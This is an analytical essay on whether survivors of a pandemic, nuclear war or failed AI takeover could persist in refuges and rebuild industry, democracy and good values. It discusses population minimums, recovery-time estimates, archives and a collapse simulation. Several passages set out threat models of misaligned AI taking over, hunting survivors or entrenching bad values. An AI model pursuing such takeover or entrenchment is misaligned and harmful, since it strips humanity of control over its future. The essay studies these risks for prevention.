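| Permanently staffed bunker | Strong | Strong | Decades, if its farms work | Good while it stays secret | Weak, because it can't move and gives off heat |
| Submarine | Strong while at sea | Strong | Months, or perhaps years after conversion | Strong until it lands | Some protection from a limited adversary |
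| Remote island | Good, except for birds and ships | Depends on distance and wind | Good if it can feed itself | Good | Weak, since its location is known |
| Filtered shelter | Strong while power and filters last | Depends on its walls | Depends on its stores | Weak without guards | Weak |
| Swiss bunkers | Weak if people enter after infection | Strong for weeks or months | About four and a half months | Moderate | Weak |
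| Government bunkers | Depends on who enters and when | Strong | Mostly secret | Strong | Weak once their location is known |
| Private bunkers | Often only for weeks | Good for the worst period | Often up to a year | Depends on guards and neighbors | Weak |
| Largely uncontacted peoples | Good until someone brings a disease | Only distance protects them | Good if wild food survives | Good where access is hard | Weak |
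| Countries or states that close their borders | Good against COVID-19 before Omicron | No special protection | Depends on farms and trade | Police and armed forces | Weak |

The submarine would give partial protection only against an adversary much weaker than a superintelligence. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus that makes military drones, cars and household robots attack people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of energy and nobody was left to make more. People in a submarine in remote ocean or on an island without robots could wait for that. People in a city bunker could be killed if the machines broke through its doors before their batteries ran down.

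Islanders might also survive a more capable AI for a while if it saw no reason to hunt them. Turchin and Green warn that it could change its mind later. An island's food supply might last for centuries, but the islanders would be safe only as long as the AI chose to leave them alone.

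## Evidence on whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society

To recover, people who leave a refuge after a pandemic or a failed AI takeover must keep their group going from one generation to the next, farm well enough for their numbers to grow and for some of them to do other work, and then bring back industry. The evidence that they would succeed gets weaker at each step. Small groups have often lasted for centuries, and farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industry has arisen only once.

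Nearly all of this evidence also assumes that no hostile AI remains in control.

### How small a group can persist

Hanson based his minimum of a hundred people on the settlement of Polynesia and the Americas. These cases show that a small group can succeed, but not how often small groups do, because founders who died out left no descendants for geneticists to study.

Biologists usually define a minimum viable population as the smallest that meets a chosen standard of safety. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, for example, requires a 99% chance of lasting a hundred years and the preservation of more than 90% of the population's genetic diversity. A higher percentage or a longer period gives a larger minimum population.

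Some of the most detailed estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself come from research on spaceships whose crews would live on board for generations. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) gives a lower limit of 98 people. Its simulated crew members choose partners to limit inbreeding, and women have children with more than one man. The anthropologist John Moore had earlier suggested 150 to 180 people, partly because he restricted parenthood to a narrow range of ages. Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, suggested 14,000 to 44,000 because he wanted to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible.

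*HERITAGE* (2017) simulated crews of both kinds on a 200-year journey. Both survived, but about 20% of the people in the smaller crew were inbred to some degree. Even a tiny group could avoid inbreeding by using frozen sperm and eggs, as long as someone kept the freezers running.

Genetic diversity may not be the tightest limit on how small a surviving group can be. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compares the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours the settlers have. A larger group has an advantage because its members can share what they build. For example, fifty people may need only one well, just as ten would. A group on Earth could have more time to spare because it would not have to produce breathable air.

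Some very low estimates of how many people are needed are for a much easier task than rebuilding an industrial society. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a Mars simulation in which 22 settlers were enough to keep a colony at ten or more people for 28 years.

| Estimate | What the group has to do | Assumption behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Stay at ten or more people for 28 years | It need not last for generations |
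| 98 | Complete a voyage of many generations | People choose partners to limit inbreeding |
| About 100 | Found a new population on Earth | Successful founders of the past are a fair guide |
| 150–180 | Complete a voyage of many generations | Parents have children within a narrow range of ages |
| 14,000–44,000 | Complete such a voyage with high genetic diversity | A large loss of diversity counts as failure |

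Jebari's bunker for 150 people would meet some of these standards and fall far short of the last, but a group that falls short isn't certain to die out. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people and gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews. About 10 million people today descend from around 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

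### Why a collapse would probably leave survivors

Rodriguez considered three disasters that would kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's people. The worst would leave 800,000 survivors, wrecked infrastructure and a temporarily colder climate. She judged extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case and fairly unlikely even in the worst.

Much of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups that would all have to die out. If each of *n* groups has a chance *q* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all die out is *q* to the power *n*. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92% with eight groups of a million.

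The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A disease that birds carry between continents might be such a cause, and an AI that kept hunting people would be a much more dangerous one.

She also expects survivors to have one to ten years when they could live on leftover food while learning to produce their own. The Franklin expedition illustrates why they would need that time. More than a hundred of its men died in the Arctic, although they were fit and well supplied, because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers and already have many of the necessary skills.

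Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This is less hopeful than the RAND team's view that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. It is closer to a guess in Hanson's model that only one in fifty people who survive a disaster also survive the social collapse that follows. Applied to Rodriguez's range, that rate would leave 1,600 to 160 people, close to her minimum viable population. Neither guess comes from observing a comparable disaster, and Rodriguez says she spent only about an hour on some of the main questions in her worst case.

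### Starting again with a hundred people

Hanson argued that a very small group could not restart from where civilization left off, because a tool or skill is useful only alongside others. A nuclear engineer can earn a fortune in a rich country but has nothing to do in a poor one, and a machine soon breaks down if nobody nearby makes parts for it. People also need a large market before they can specialize. A hundred people might be too few even for a farming society.

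Such a group would therefore have to hunt and gather until it was large enough to farm, and could return to industry only after the farming population had become large and dense. Hanson thought the whole process would take less than 20,000 years if farmers spread new ideas and multiplied as quickly as they did in the past. Because survivors would have to forage and farm, he wanted hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in the refuge. He suggested rotating them in from a protected region where they could keep their skills fresh.

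Beckstead replied that this argument applies only if the people in the refuge are the sole survivors, or nearly so. He expected that after most collapses, far more people and skills would remain outside the refuge, including farmers, hunters, people who already live off the grid and some largely uncontacted peoples. Residents of a refuge could still help by teaching others to farm or forage, but they would be a small share of the people able to do so.

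The two positions are compatible. With a hundred survivors, Hanson is probably right that stored machines would rust before anyone could use them. With 800,000, some groups might keep a foundry or a small power plant running from the start, and a store of spare parts would be valuable. The difficult cases are in between, with thousands of survivors who live too far apart to trade.

### Food and population growth

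Several societies invented farming independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez takes this as a sign that people would invent farming again if they lost it, and most survivors would not lose it. But *Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019) attributes the rise of farming at that time to an unprecedented combination of warmth and stable weather. People who had to farm in a much hotter or less predictable climate could not count on the same success.

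Survivors would also need to farm efficiently. In a draft on technological stagnation posted in 2022, Rodriguez summarizes the practical requirements from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's 2014 book about rebuilding civilization. With crop rotation, manure, crushed bones and simple seed drills, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work. Without that knowledge, a community might get stuck growing barely enough food to live on, because nobody would dare to risk part of the harvest on a new method.

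Small communities can grow quickly when nothing goes badly wrong. *The Population Paradox*, a UC Santa Barbara study of ten small subsistence populations, reports that catastrophes would have had to strike the fastest-growing ones every couple of years to stop their growth, and some of the others perhaps every fifty years. At 1% growth a year, 10,000 people become 10 million in about 700 years. Yet according to Hanson, hunter-gatherers took a quarter of a million years to double their numbers, so something must have held them back for most of prehistory.

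Survivors from modern societies might also have fewer children than past farmers did. Many people now want only one or two, and a disaster would not necessarily change that. Losing access to contraception would probably raise birth rates for a while, but a society that recovered quickly might return to small families long before its population reached today's level. It could then have working industry but far fewer people than today to specialize or invent things.

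### The Black Death and the Americas

The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Its survivors inherited the land, animals and tools of the dead, which left some with up to twice as much as before. Some historians think the resulting high wages later encouraged people in Britain to invent labor-saving machines. Others disagree. Rodriguez cites Gregory Clark, who found that the gains disappeared within a century, and Carl Benedikt Frey, who points out that the plague also struck countries that did not industrialize first.

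Europe's recovery shows that a society can lose perhaps half its people without collapsing. But most Europeans at the time were peasants who grew their own food. A village that lost half its families could still plow with the same oxen, but a computer chip factory that lost half its engineers might be unable to make anything, and its suppliers would have lost half their staff too.

The population of the Americas may have fallen by as much as 90% after Europeans arrived, although nobody knows how many people lived there before. Smallpox and measles killed people who were also suffering war, forced labor and the loss of their land. Many peoples survived, but their large states did not, and Europeans took control of what remained.

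The Americas after European contact are a poor guide to whether survivors of a global pandemic could rebuild alone, because such a pandemic would leave no healthy continent from which conquerors or helpers could come. They more closely resemble a lasting AI takeover, in which survivors could grow in number again without regaining control.

Modern countries have rebuilt quickly after wars that destroyed much of their industry. Hanson attributes such recoveries to strong habits of cooperation. But these countries could buy food and machines from abroad, which nobody could do if industry had stopped everywhere.

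### Was industry bound to arise?

Mokyr argues that industry arose through a lucky combination of cultural habits in Europe. If so, it might never have arisen without that combination. Beckstead adds that even survivors who knew Western science might not rebuild an advanced civilization, because some of the necessary conditions might be missing the second time.

More optimistic historians point to earlier societies that seem to have come close to industrializing. Ancient Rome had growing trade, coal production and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machines. On one view, only bad luck stopped these societies. On another, they lacked something Britain had, such as cheap coal and expensive labor, or a culture that rewarded invention.

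The fact that industry arose only once is weak evidence of how rare its causes are. Ideas and goods already traveled around the world in the eighteenth century, so once one country had industrialized, others copied it before they could industrialize independently.

Unlike the first inventors, survivors would also know that engines and electric light are possible, and they could take old ones apart. But having examples does not always let people reproduce a technology. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for more than a thousand years without knowing how to make the material properly.

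Small populations are especially prone to such losses. Most students learn a craft slightly less well than their teacher. In a large population, a few will surpass the teacher and pass on their improvements, but a village with one blacksmith and two apprentices may get worse at ironwork with each generation.

### Rodriguez's estimate of the delay

Rodriguez started with the roughly 10,000 years between the first farming and the first industry. If that was a typical length of time, another society might also need about 10,000 years on average, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. If Britain industrialized unusually early, as would happen in only one in ten possible histories, the average would be about 90,000 years.

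She then guessed how much faster survivors could rebuild by using what the old civilization left behind. In her guesses below, a factor of 2 means twice as fast.

| Influence on the pace of recovery | Factor |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, set against used-up resources | 0.5–1.5 |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1–2 |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
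| Some people's rejection of technology | 0.9–1 |

Multiplying these factors gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first attempt. This cuts the average delay to 100–3,700 years, or 1,000–33,000 years if Britain was unusually early.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. Without that factor, survivors would progress at between half and nine times the original speed. Rodriguez calls this part of her reasoning very speculative. These institutions and values also seem unlikely to last in a group that has gone several generations without schools, courts and laboratories.

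To turn the delay into a probability, she compared it with the risk of natural extinction. Her results match a simple race between two events, each of which could happen in any year. If recovery would take *R* years on average and natural extinction would take *E* years, the chance that recovery comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *R*).

The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *E* is at least 870,000 years. With *R* at 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is then about 97%, and with a much shorter *R* it exceeds 99%. The shorter record of our own species shows only that *E* is almost certainly above 14,000 years. If *E* is 14,000 years and *R* is still 30,000, the chance falls to 32%.

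These percentages exclude wars, other disasters that people cause, and the possibility that some lasting obstacle keeps people from ever industrializing. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and warned when she posted it that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

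### Would there be enough fuel?

Britain industrialized with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of the world's most accessible coal and oil is now gone. Critics of the optimistic estimates worry that a second industrial revolution would lack cheap energy.

Hanson thought this would matter little, because past growth rates do not seem to have depended much on natural resources. Rodriguez points to coal still near the surface. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, double Great Britain's output in 1850. But the mine depends on huge machines and railways. Survivors with shovels would dig up far less coal, and they might live on another continent.

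Charcoal could replace some coal, and it burns hotter and more cleanly, but producing it needs a lot of land. Suppose a hectare of managed forest yields five tons of dry wood a year, and a quarter of that weight becomes charcoal. Replacing the 50 million tons of coal that Britain produced in 1850 would then take 40 million hectares, nearly twice the area of Great Britain. A small population with large forests could manage on charcoal for a long time, but a growing industrial country might not.

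Wind and water can provide electricity without fuel. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000, so one windmill could support roughly one person at that standard. Survivors would begin with much less energy, and they could save some by melting scrap metal instead of smelting ore.

Depleted fuels therefore seem more likely to delay recovery from a first collapse than to prevent it. Rodriguez is less confident about a society that collapses several times, since each attempt to rebuild would use up more of the easily reached fuel.

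### What recovery measures could supply

A recovery measure helps only if it provides something survivors would otherwise lack. For example, more grain would not help a town that has plenty of food but has lost the people who ran its waterworks.

#### Books and archives

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 700,000 of them are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Most general knowledge would therefore survive a disaster without special effort.

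After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's librarian to consider burying microfilm copies of the most important printed works. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but he and Conant dropped it, partly because they thought many university libraries would probably escape bombing anyway.

Finding the right book and understanding it may be harder. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, distinguish between knowing facts and knowing how to do something, such as knowing what a bicycle is and being able to ride one. They suggest borrowing from research on warning distant generations about nuclear waste. A society can keep teaching people what an archive is for, or build markers that visitors can understand without being taught. Short manuals for particular jobs, tested with ordinary tools, would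 probably help more than another copy of a large library.

Some of the most useful instructions are simple ones for purifying water, making soap, digging latrines, and mixing sugar, salt and water into a drink for people with diarrhea. These measures could prevent many deaths without modern hospitals.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes a much more ambitious archive on the Moon. It would hold 30 million books and 84.5 million journal articles, along with films, satellite images and genetic data from known species. A laser link from Earth would keep adding material, including a record of the events that led to a disaster.

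The books and articles would take up about 145 terabytes and fit on fewer than ten large hard drives. The whole collection would be about 10,700 terabytes, mostly genetic data. The laser that NASA has demonstrated could send more than 1,000 terabytes a year. That is more than enough for new books, articles and films, but not for the satellite images.

The archive would serve people already living on the Moon, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on whether the lunar settlement could support itself. Survivors on Earth who had lost industry could not reach it, so a cheaper archive in a salt mine or a village school would be far more useful to them.

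An AI model stored on a laptop could make an archive easier to use. A survivor could describe a broken pump and ask what to try next without knowing which manual to look for. But the laptop would need electricity and would eventually fail, and a confident-sounding mistake about medicine or chemistry could kill someone. People might also refuse to trust the model after a disaster caused by AI. Researchers could test the idea by giving people with no relevant training an offline model, paper manuals or both, and comparing how many in each group manage to repair a pump.

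#### Seeds and food

Modern farms often buy new seed every year, so a break in trade could leave farmers with nothing suitable to plant. Seed banks address this problem. The largest backup store, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, holds more than a million samples from nearly every country. But it is on an Arctic island, so survivors without ships would depend on smaller collections nearer home. Each sample is also small, so farmers would have to multiply it for several seasons before it could feed a town.

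Seeds can't help immediately if dust has blocked the sunlight. Stored food, fishing, cold-tolerant crops and the factory-made foods that García Martínez and colleagues studied could keep people alive until harvests return. Blanco and colleagues cite research in which the famine after a nuclear war affects more than five billion people. In such a famine, these foods could save far more people than a refuge could hold. They would also preserve the large, skilled population that industry depends on.

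Some methods of feeding survivors need the industry that a collapse would destroy. A factory that makes protein from hydrogen needs reliable electricity and trained staff, so it suits a country that has lost its harvests but kept its power grid. Fishing nets and hardy seed potatoes would be more useful if the grid failed.

#### Tools and regional plans

A few precise tools could save generations of work. The first accurate metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years to develop, according to Rodriguez, but someone who finds a good lead screw (the long threaded rod in a lathe) can use it to cut many more. Storing such parts in several regions would be worthwhile.

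The things industry needs are far apart, a problem that regional planning addresses and no single store can solve. Natural rubber grows only in the tropics, for example, while a suitable ore or a skilled toolmaker may be thousands of miles away. Planners can find out in advance what their region could make without imports, store some of what it could not, and decide who would run essential services. Rankings of islands by food, energy and isolation tend to favor Australia, New Zealand and Iceland. Even a high-ranking country with excellent farmland could fail if nobody had planned how to move food without imported diesel.

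### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco and colleagues published a model in April 2026 that follows ten imagined societies for a thousand years. Each society starts with a stock of resources, uses a fixed amount every year, and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a number of inactive years (the recovery delay), it restarts with a fraction of its original stock (the recovery fraction). The duty cycle is the share of the thousand years in which the society functions.

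In one scenario, called Ouroboros, the society starts with 800 units of resources, uses 1.3 a year, and faces no random disasters. The first stock lasts about 615 years (800 ÷ 1.3). After a collapse and a recovery delay of 70 years, the society restarts with 280 units (a recovery fraction of 0.35), which last about 215 years.

| Years | State of the society |
|---|---|
| 0–615 | Functioning |
| 615–685 | Collapsed |
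| 685–901 | Functioning |
| 901–971 | Collapsed |
| 971–1,000 | Functioning |

It is inactive for 140 of the 1,000 years, so its duty cycle is 86%. The average over 200 runs with slightly varied numbers was about 87%.

By the same arithmetic, raising the recovery fraction to 0.6 makes the second stock last about 369 years, so the second collapse falls outside the thousand-year period and the duty cycle becomes 93%. Cutting the delay from 70 years to 35 also gives a duty cycle of 93%, although the society still collapses twice.

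The thousand-year limit makes the original scenario look better than it is, because nothing goes wrong in the first 615 years. If the later pattern continued indefinitely, the society would function for 215 of every 285 years, or about 75% of the time.

Across the seven scenarios that always end in collapse, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually made the most difference. Blanco and colleagues conclude that modest investments in resilience could have large effects. They also say that a higher recovery fraction delays the first collapse in the Ouroboros scenario, but this is inconsistent with their equations, in which the fraction has no effect until a collapse has happened.

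The model cannot show whether survivors would rebuild, because it assumes that society restarts automatically after the delay, however many people have died. Blanco and colleagues also chose the delays and fractions to fit each story rather than deriving them from observation. Running the model 200 times shows how much the results vary under these assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

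The model also cannot measure the value of an archive. Blanco and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge would raise the recovery fraction, but in the equations that fraction only sets the stock of resources. A separate parameter sets how much technology survives a collapse. Changing it has almost no effect on the results, because technology in the model does not help anyone find resources or recover sooner.

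Misaligned AI is one of the causes of the model's random disasters. It can cause a society to collapse, but the society still restarts after the usual delay. The equations don't include the possibility of an AI that stays in power and prevents people from rebuilding.

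## Arguments about what a rebuilt civilization would be worth

If a refuge saves humanity from extinction, the long-run benefit depends on the civilization that the survivors' descendants build. It might be free and happy, or it might be a lasting tyranny. It might also build a misaligned AI of its own and lose everything a second time. A simple formula separates these possibilities from the question of whether the refuge works:

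long-run value = *p* × *r* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the measure turns extinction into survival, *r* is the chance that the survivors rebuild, and *v* is the average value of the rebuilt future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a good future is 1. The formula leaves out the value of survivors' lives if they never rebuild. Someone who cares about those people for their own sake would want to add it.

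Suppose a refuge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction (*p* = 0.001), and the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding (*r* = 0.5). If they rebuild, they have a 60% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 40% chance of losing the future to AI, worth 0. The expected value of a rebuilt civilization, *v*, is then 0.6, and the refuge is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.0003.

A future lost to AI could also be worse than extinction, for instance if the AI created vast numbers of suffering beings. If such a future is worth −2, *v* becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the refuge is worth −0.0001. These numbers are invented, but the sign of the result depends entirely on *v*, so when *v* is negative, a stronger bunker or a better seed store makes the expected outcome worse. With a lost future at −2, the refuge is worth having only if the chance of a good future exceeds two-thirds.

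A recovery measure often helps people who would have survived anyway. For such a measure, *p* is the chance of a collapse that leaves survivors, and *r* is the increase in their chance of rebuilding. Some measures also change *v*. If an archive raised the chance of a good future from 60% to 70%, *v* in the second example would rise from −0.2 to +0.1, and the refuge would become worthwhile. For people who hide from an AI that stays in power, *r* is close to zero, so *v* hardly matters.

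### Would democracy and good values return?

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead argued that a catastrophe could damage the long-run future even if nearly all of the survivors' descendants regained modern technology. Along with industry, the last few centuries brought the spread of democracy, the abolition of slavery, religious tolerance and greater equality for women. He knew of no other period with comparable progress, and historians do not agree on what caused this progress.

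He compared humanity to someone who looks after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. If a storm tore off 40% of the branches and the sapling survived, its owner still could not be confident that it would grow into a great redwood. Past disasters provide little reassurance. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed roughly 5% of the world's people or fewer. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began and so could not have interrupted it.

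Beckstead also described how the damage might happen. A disaster that mainly struck open societies would leave authoritarian states relatively stronger. During a long stall in scientific progress, a dictatorship might take hold and use advanced technology to make its power permanent. He still guessed that civilization was significantly more likely than not to recover fully.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in an August 2025 essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series about how to improve the long-run future if humanity survives. He thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history ran again, so if a catastrophe destroyed existing democracies, the rebuilt world would probably have fewer of them. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded.

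OscarD (2026) replies in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* that this is "too hasty." In the post's scenario, a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war that turns nuclear, and the resulting cold and hunger reduce the world's population to less than a billion.

In this scenario, democracies might survive better than dictatorships. Bombs would devastate the United States and Europe, but Russia and China would suffer badly too. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are far from the likely targets and unusually democratic. OscarD's post bases this list partly on answers from AI language models, though it also cites a study that favors Australia and New Zealand. The argument may not hold for a pandemic or a failed AI takeover, which would not necessarily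 spare the same countries.

OscarD agrees with MacAskill that a rebuilt world would probably be less democratic than today's, but still thinks democracy is likely to return. One reason is that the survivors would live in many separate communities, and those that industrialized first would have the most influence on the new world. In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries grow richer in the long run when many people have a share in government. If they are right, the first communities to industrialize would tend to be democracies, even if most communities were not.

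The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) cites the same theory but puts less weight on it. The center, a research group that prioritizes reducing suffering, considers technology more inevitable than democracy because rival states need technology to compete in war. It points to China as a successful, technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

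OscarD also had an AI model list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. If each of 36 isolated communities had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would do so. But that community might not be the first to industrialize, and many of the 74 civilizations influenced one another. OscarD calls this evidence weak.

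Survivors who remembered democracy would not have to reinvent it. OscarD expects memories of democracy to remain fairly strong in places like Australia if recovery takes tens or hundreds of years, though perhaps not if it takes thousands.

A catastrophe could favor either ruthless or cooperative survivors. In the first months, ruthless people might do best by looting. Over several years, cooperative communities might do better than armed loners, and OscarD leans toward this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a society can also keep order through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to its own members and indifference to outsiders.

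### Good luck or lasting progress?

Aldred (2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which civilization collapses, 90% of people die, and technology later recovers fully. Aldred then asked in how many of these worlds people would end up with worse values than before, and in how many they would have better ones.

The few answers varied widely. One reader expected worse values in 50 worlds, similar values in 20 and better values in 30. Another expected worse values in 69 and better values in only one. A third thought better values slightly more likely than worse ones. These are guesses, and the readers had not agreed on what would count as better.

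Much of the disagreement is about whether today's values are unusually good for a society at our level of technology. If they are, a rebuilt civilization would probably have worse values, just as someone who has rolled a six will probably roll lower next time. If our values are about average, a rebuilt civilization's values are as likely to be better as worse.

It is hard to tell from inside one history whether our own society is unusually enlightened. OscarD observes that Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too. People judge other societies by the values they grew up with, so almost any society will look unusually enlightened to its own members. OscarD still finds the direct case for moral progress very strong. Abolishing slavery, for example, removes an enormous harm, whoever is judging.

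But real progress may have depended on luck. MacAskill thinks slavery was abolished because of particular campaigns and cultural changes that might not have happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that slavery would have lasted forever even if the South had won the American Civil War, though it thinks the modern world would probably have been somewhat worse. It also suggests that technological progress may require fairly peaceful conditions, in which case any advanced society would tend to be fairly peaceful.

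The history of separate world regions offers some evidence about whether a rebuilt civilization would develop technology again. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific developed along similar paths at different speeds, despite having little contact with one another for most of history. He added that many historians distrust claims of inevitability. Beckstead guessed that there is even less agreement about whether social progress was inevitable.

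Even if today's values are partly the result of luck, a collapse would not erase all of them. Suppose our society's values score 80 out of 100, and those of an average society with our technology score 50. If survivors passed on 70% of our advantage, the rebuilt society would score 71 on average. If they passed on only 10%, it would score 53. Survivors who still had schools, books and living grandparents might pass on much of the advantage. If only a few hundred people survived and their descendants foraged for centuries, the values of the society they eventually rebuilt would be much closer to a random draw from societies with our technology.

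The size of the surviving group also matters because the habits and prejudices of 150 survivors could shape the next civilization for a very long time, whereas no small group would decide what it believes if 800 million people survived. A bunker with residents chosen by lottery, as Jebari proposed, might therefore have different long-run effects from a submarine with a military crew or a shelter full of people who could afford a place.

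Catastrophes may also tend to strike better-than-average societies. A single world government could prevent most large wars, but it could also be a tyranny. A world of many independent states has more freedom but also more ways for a war to start. If this is right, a society that a war destroys is likely to be freer than the historical average, and its replacement is likely to be less free.

On balance, the evidence gives a modest reason to expect somewhat worse values after a very severe collapse, but little reason for confidence. Even a temporary decline could matter. In a reply to OscarD, Denkenberger warned that people might build advanced AI before their values recovered, and that the AI could then make the worse values permanent. He also thought a collapsed world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian state.

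### A second encounter with advanced AI

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* considers a world in which engineered diseases bring down civilization without killing everyone, and AI research goes backward for many decades. The collapse might prevent a misaligned AI from killing everyone, or only delay the disaster by a century or so. A delay would help only if people used the time to learn how to make AI safer instead of repeating the same race knowing no more than before.

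The cause of the collapse affects how worried the survivors should be about building advanced AI again. Suppose people originally thought advanced AI was equally likely to be easy to control, with a 10% chance of disaster, or hard to control, with a 90% chance. The overall chance of disaster was 50%. If misaligned AI then causes a disaster, the hard case becomes nine times as likely as the easy one, and a second attempt under the same conditions has an 82% chance of disaster.

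In the first example with the formula, this would cut the chance of a good future from 60% to 18%. A refuge that saved people from a failed AI takeover could therefore have a much lower *v* than one that saved them from an asteroid, unless the survivors learned something from the failure. A pandemic that terrorists made with an AI's help would be much weaker evidence about whether AI can be controlled.

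Society might also collapse after it has built advanced AI safely, for example in a nuclear war between states that both have it. The survivors would have to go through the dangerous period of developing AI again. If each attempt carries an independent 10% risk of AI catastrophe, and half of the successful attempts are followed by a collapse, the eventual chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

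But the attempts may not be independent. If AI is easy to control for reasons that never change, then a society that succeeds once will probably succeed again. With the earlier numbers, one success would cut the estimated risk of the next attempt from 50% to 18%.

#### Would the first disaster serve as a warning?

Survivors of an AI disaster would know about a danger that people today can only predict. They might ban advanced AI, build it more slowly, or insist on international control.

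MacAskill expects such warnings to have a real but limited effect. He says the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees that the effect would be small and adds that a catastrophe could leave countries more suspicious of one another. But experience with earlier outbreaks probably helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly, so people can keep useful knowledge even when governments neglect to prepare.

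People might also learn the wrong lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI disaster mild enough to serve as a warning would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. They imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies responding that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

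Their argument applies to a disaster that leaves AI companies in business. After a collapse, there would be no AI industry left to do any lobbying, perhaps for centuries, but the memory of what happened could also fade in that time. By the time people could make computer chips again, the story of the AI disaster might sound like a legend, and some of them might want to find out whether it was true.

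A rebuilt civilization that knew advanced AI was possible would also be tempted to build it. The first civilization spent decades on methods that led nowhere, but its successor would know roughly which methods had worked. Investors could fund those early, and progress might be faster the second time.

#### Would survivors repeat the race?

A smaller population would probably support fewer AI projects, and scarce electricity and chips would slow them. Theoretical work on AI safety needs much less equipment, so it might get ahead of AI development while computers were still rare, a possibility that has given some people hope.

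War could undo the advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that international conflict, usually war, drove countries to develop nuclear weapons. The United States built its first bombs during the Second World War, India's program followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its defeat by India in 1971. War speeds up research, makes governments more willing to take risks and makes agreements harder to reach. Hostile states in a rebuilt world could therefore race to build AI even if they all remembered the first disaster.

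#### What would survivors inherit?

Nearly all research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is stored in digital files. The flash memory in many computers can start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer but have moving parts that fail. Survivors who restored electricity after fifty years might find that most computers no longer started.

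Copying the files to new devices could preserve them much longer than any single device would last. A few gigabytes of research papers cost almost nothing to copy, so even a poor community that still had working computers might manage it. Copying would fail if nobody could make new computers before the old ones wore out. One archive in the Arctic holds software on film that is meant to last 500 to 1,000 years, but people would need to find it and have suitable equipment to read it.

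Researchers learn some things from experience that are never written down, such as which methods fail and which strange results to take seriously. If a thousand people had this experience and a disaster killed 99% of humanity at random, about ten of the thousand would survive, probably on different continents and busy finding food. Farming skills would survive far better because so many people have them.

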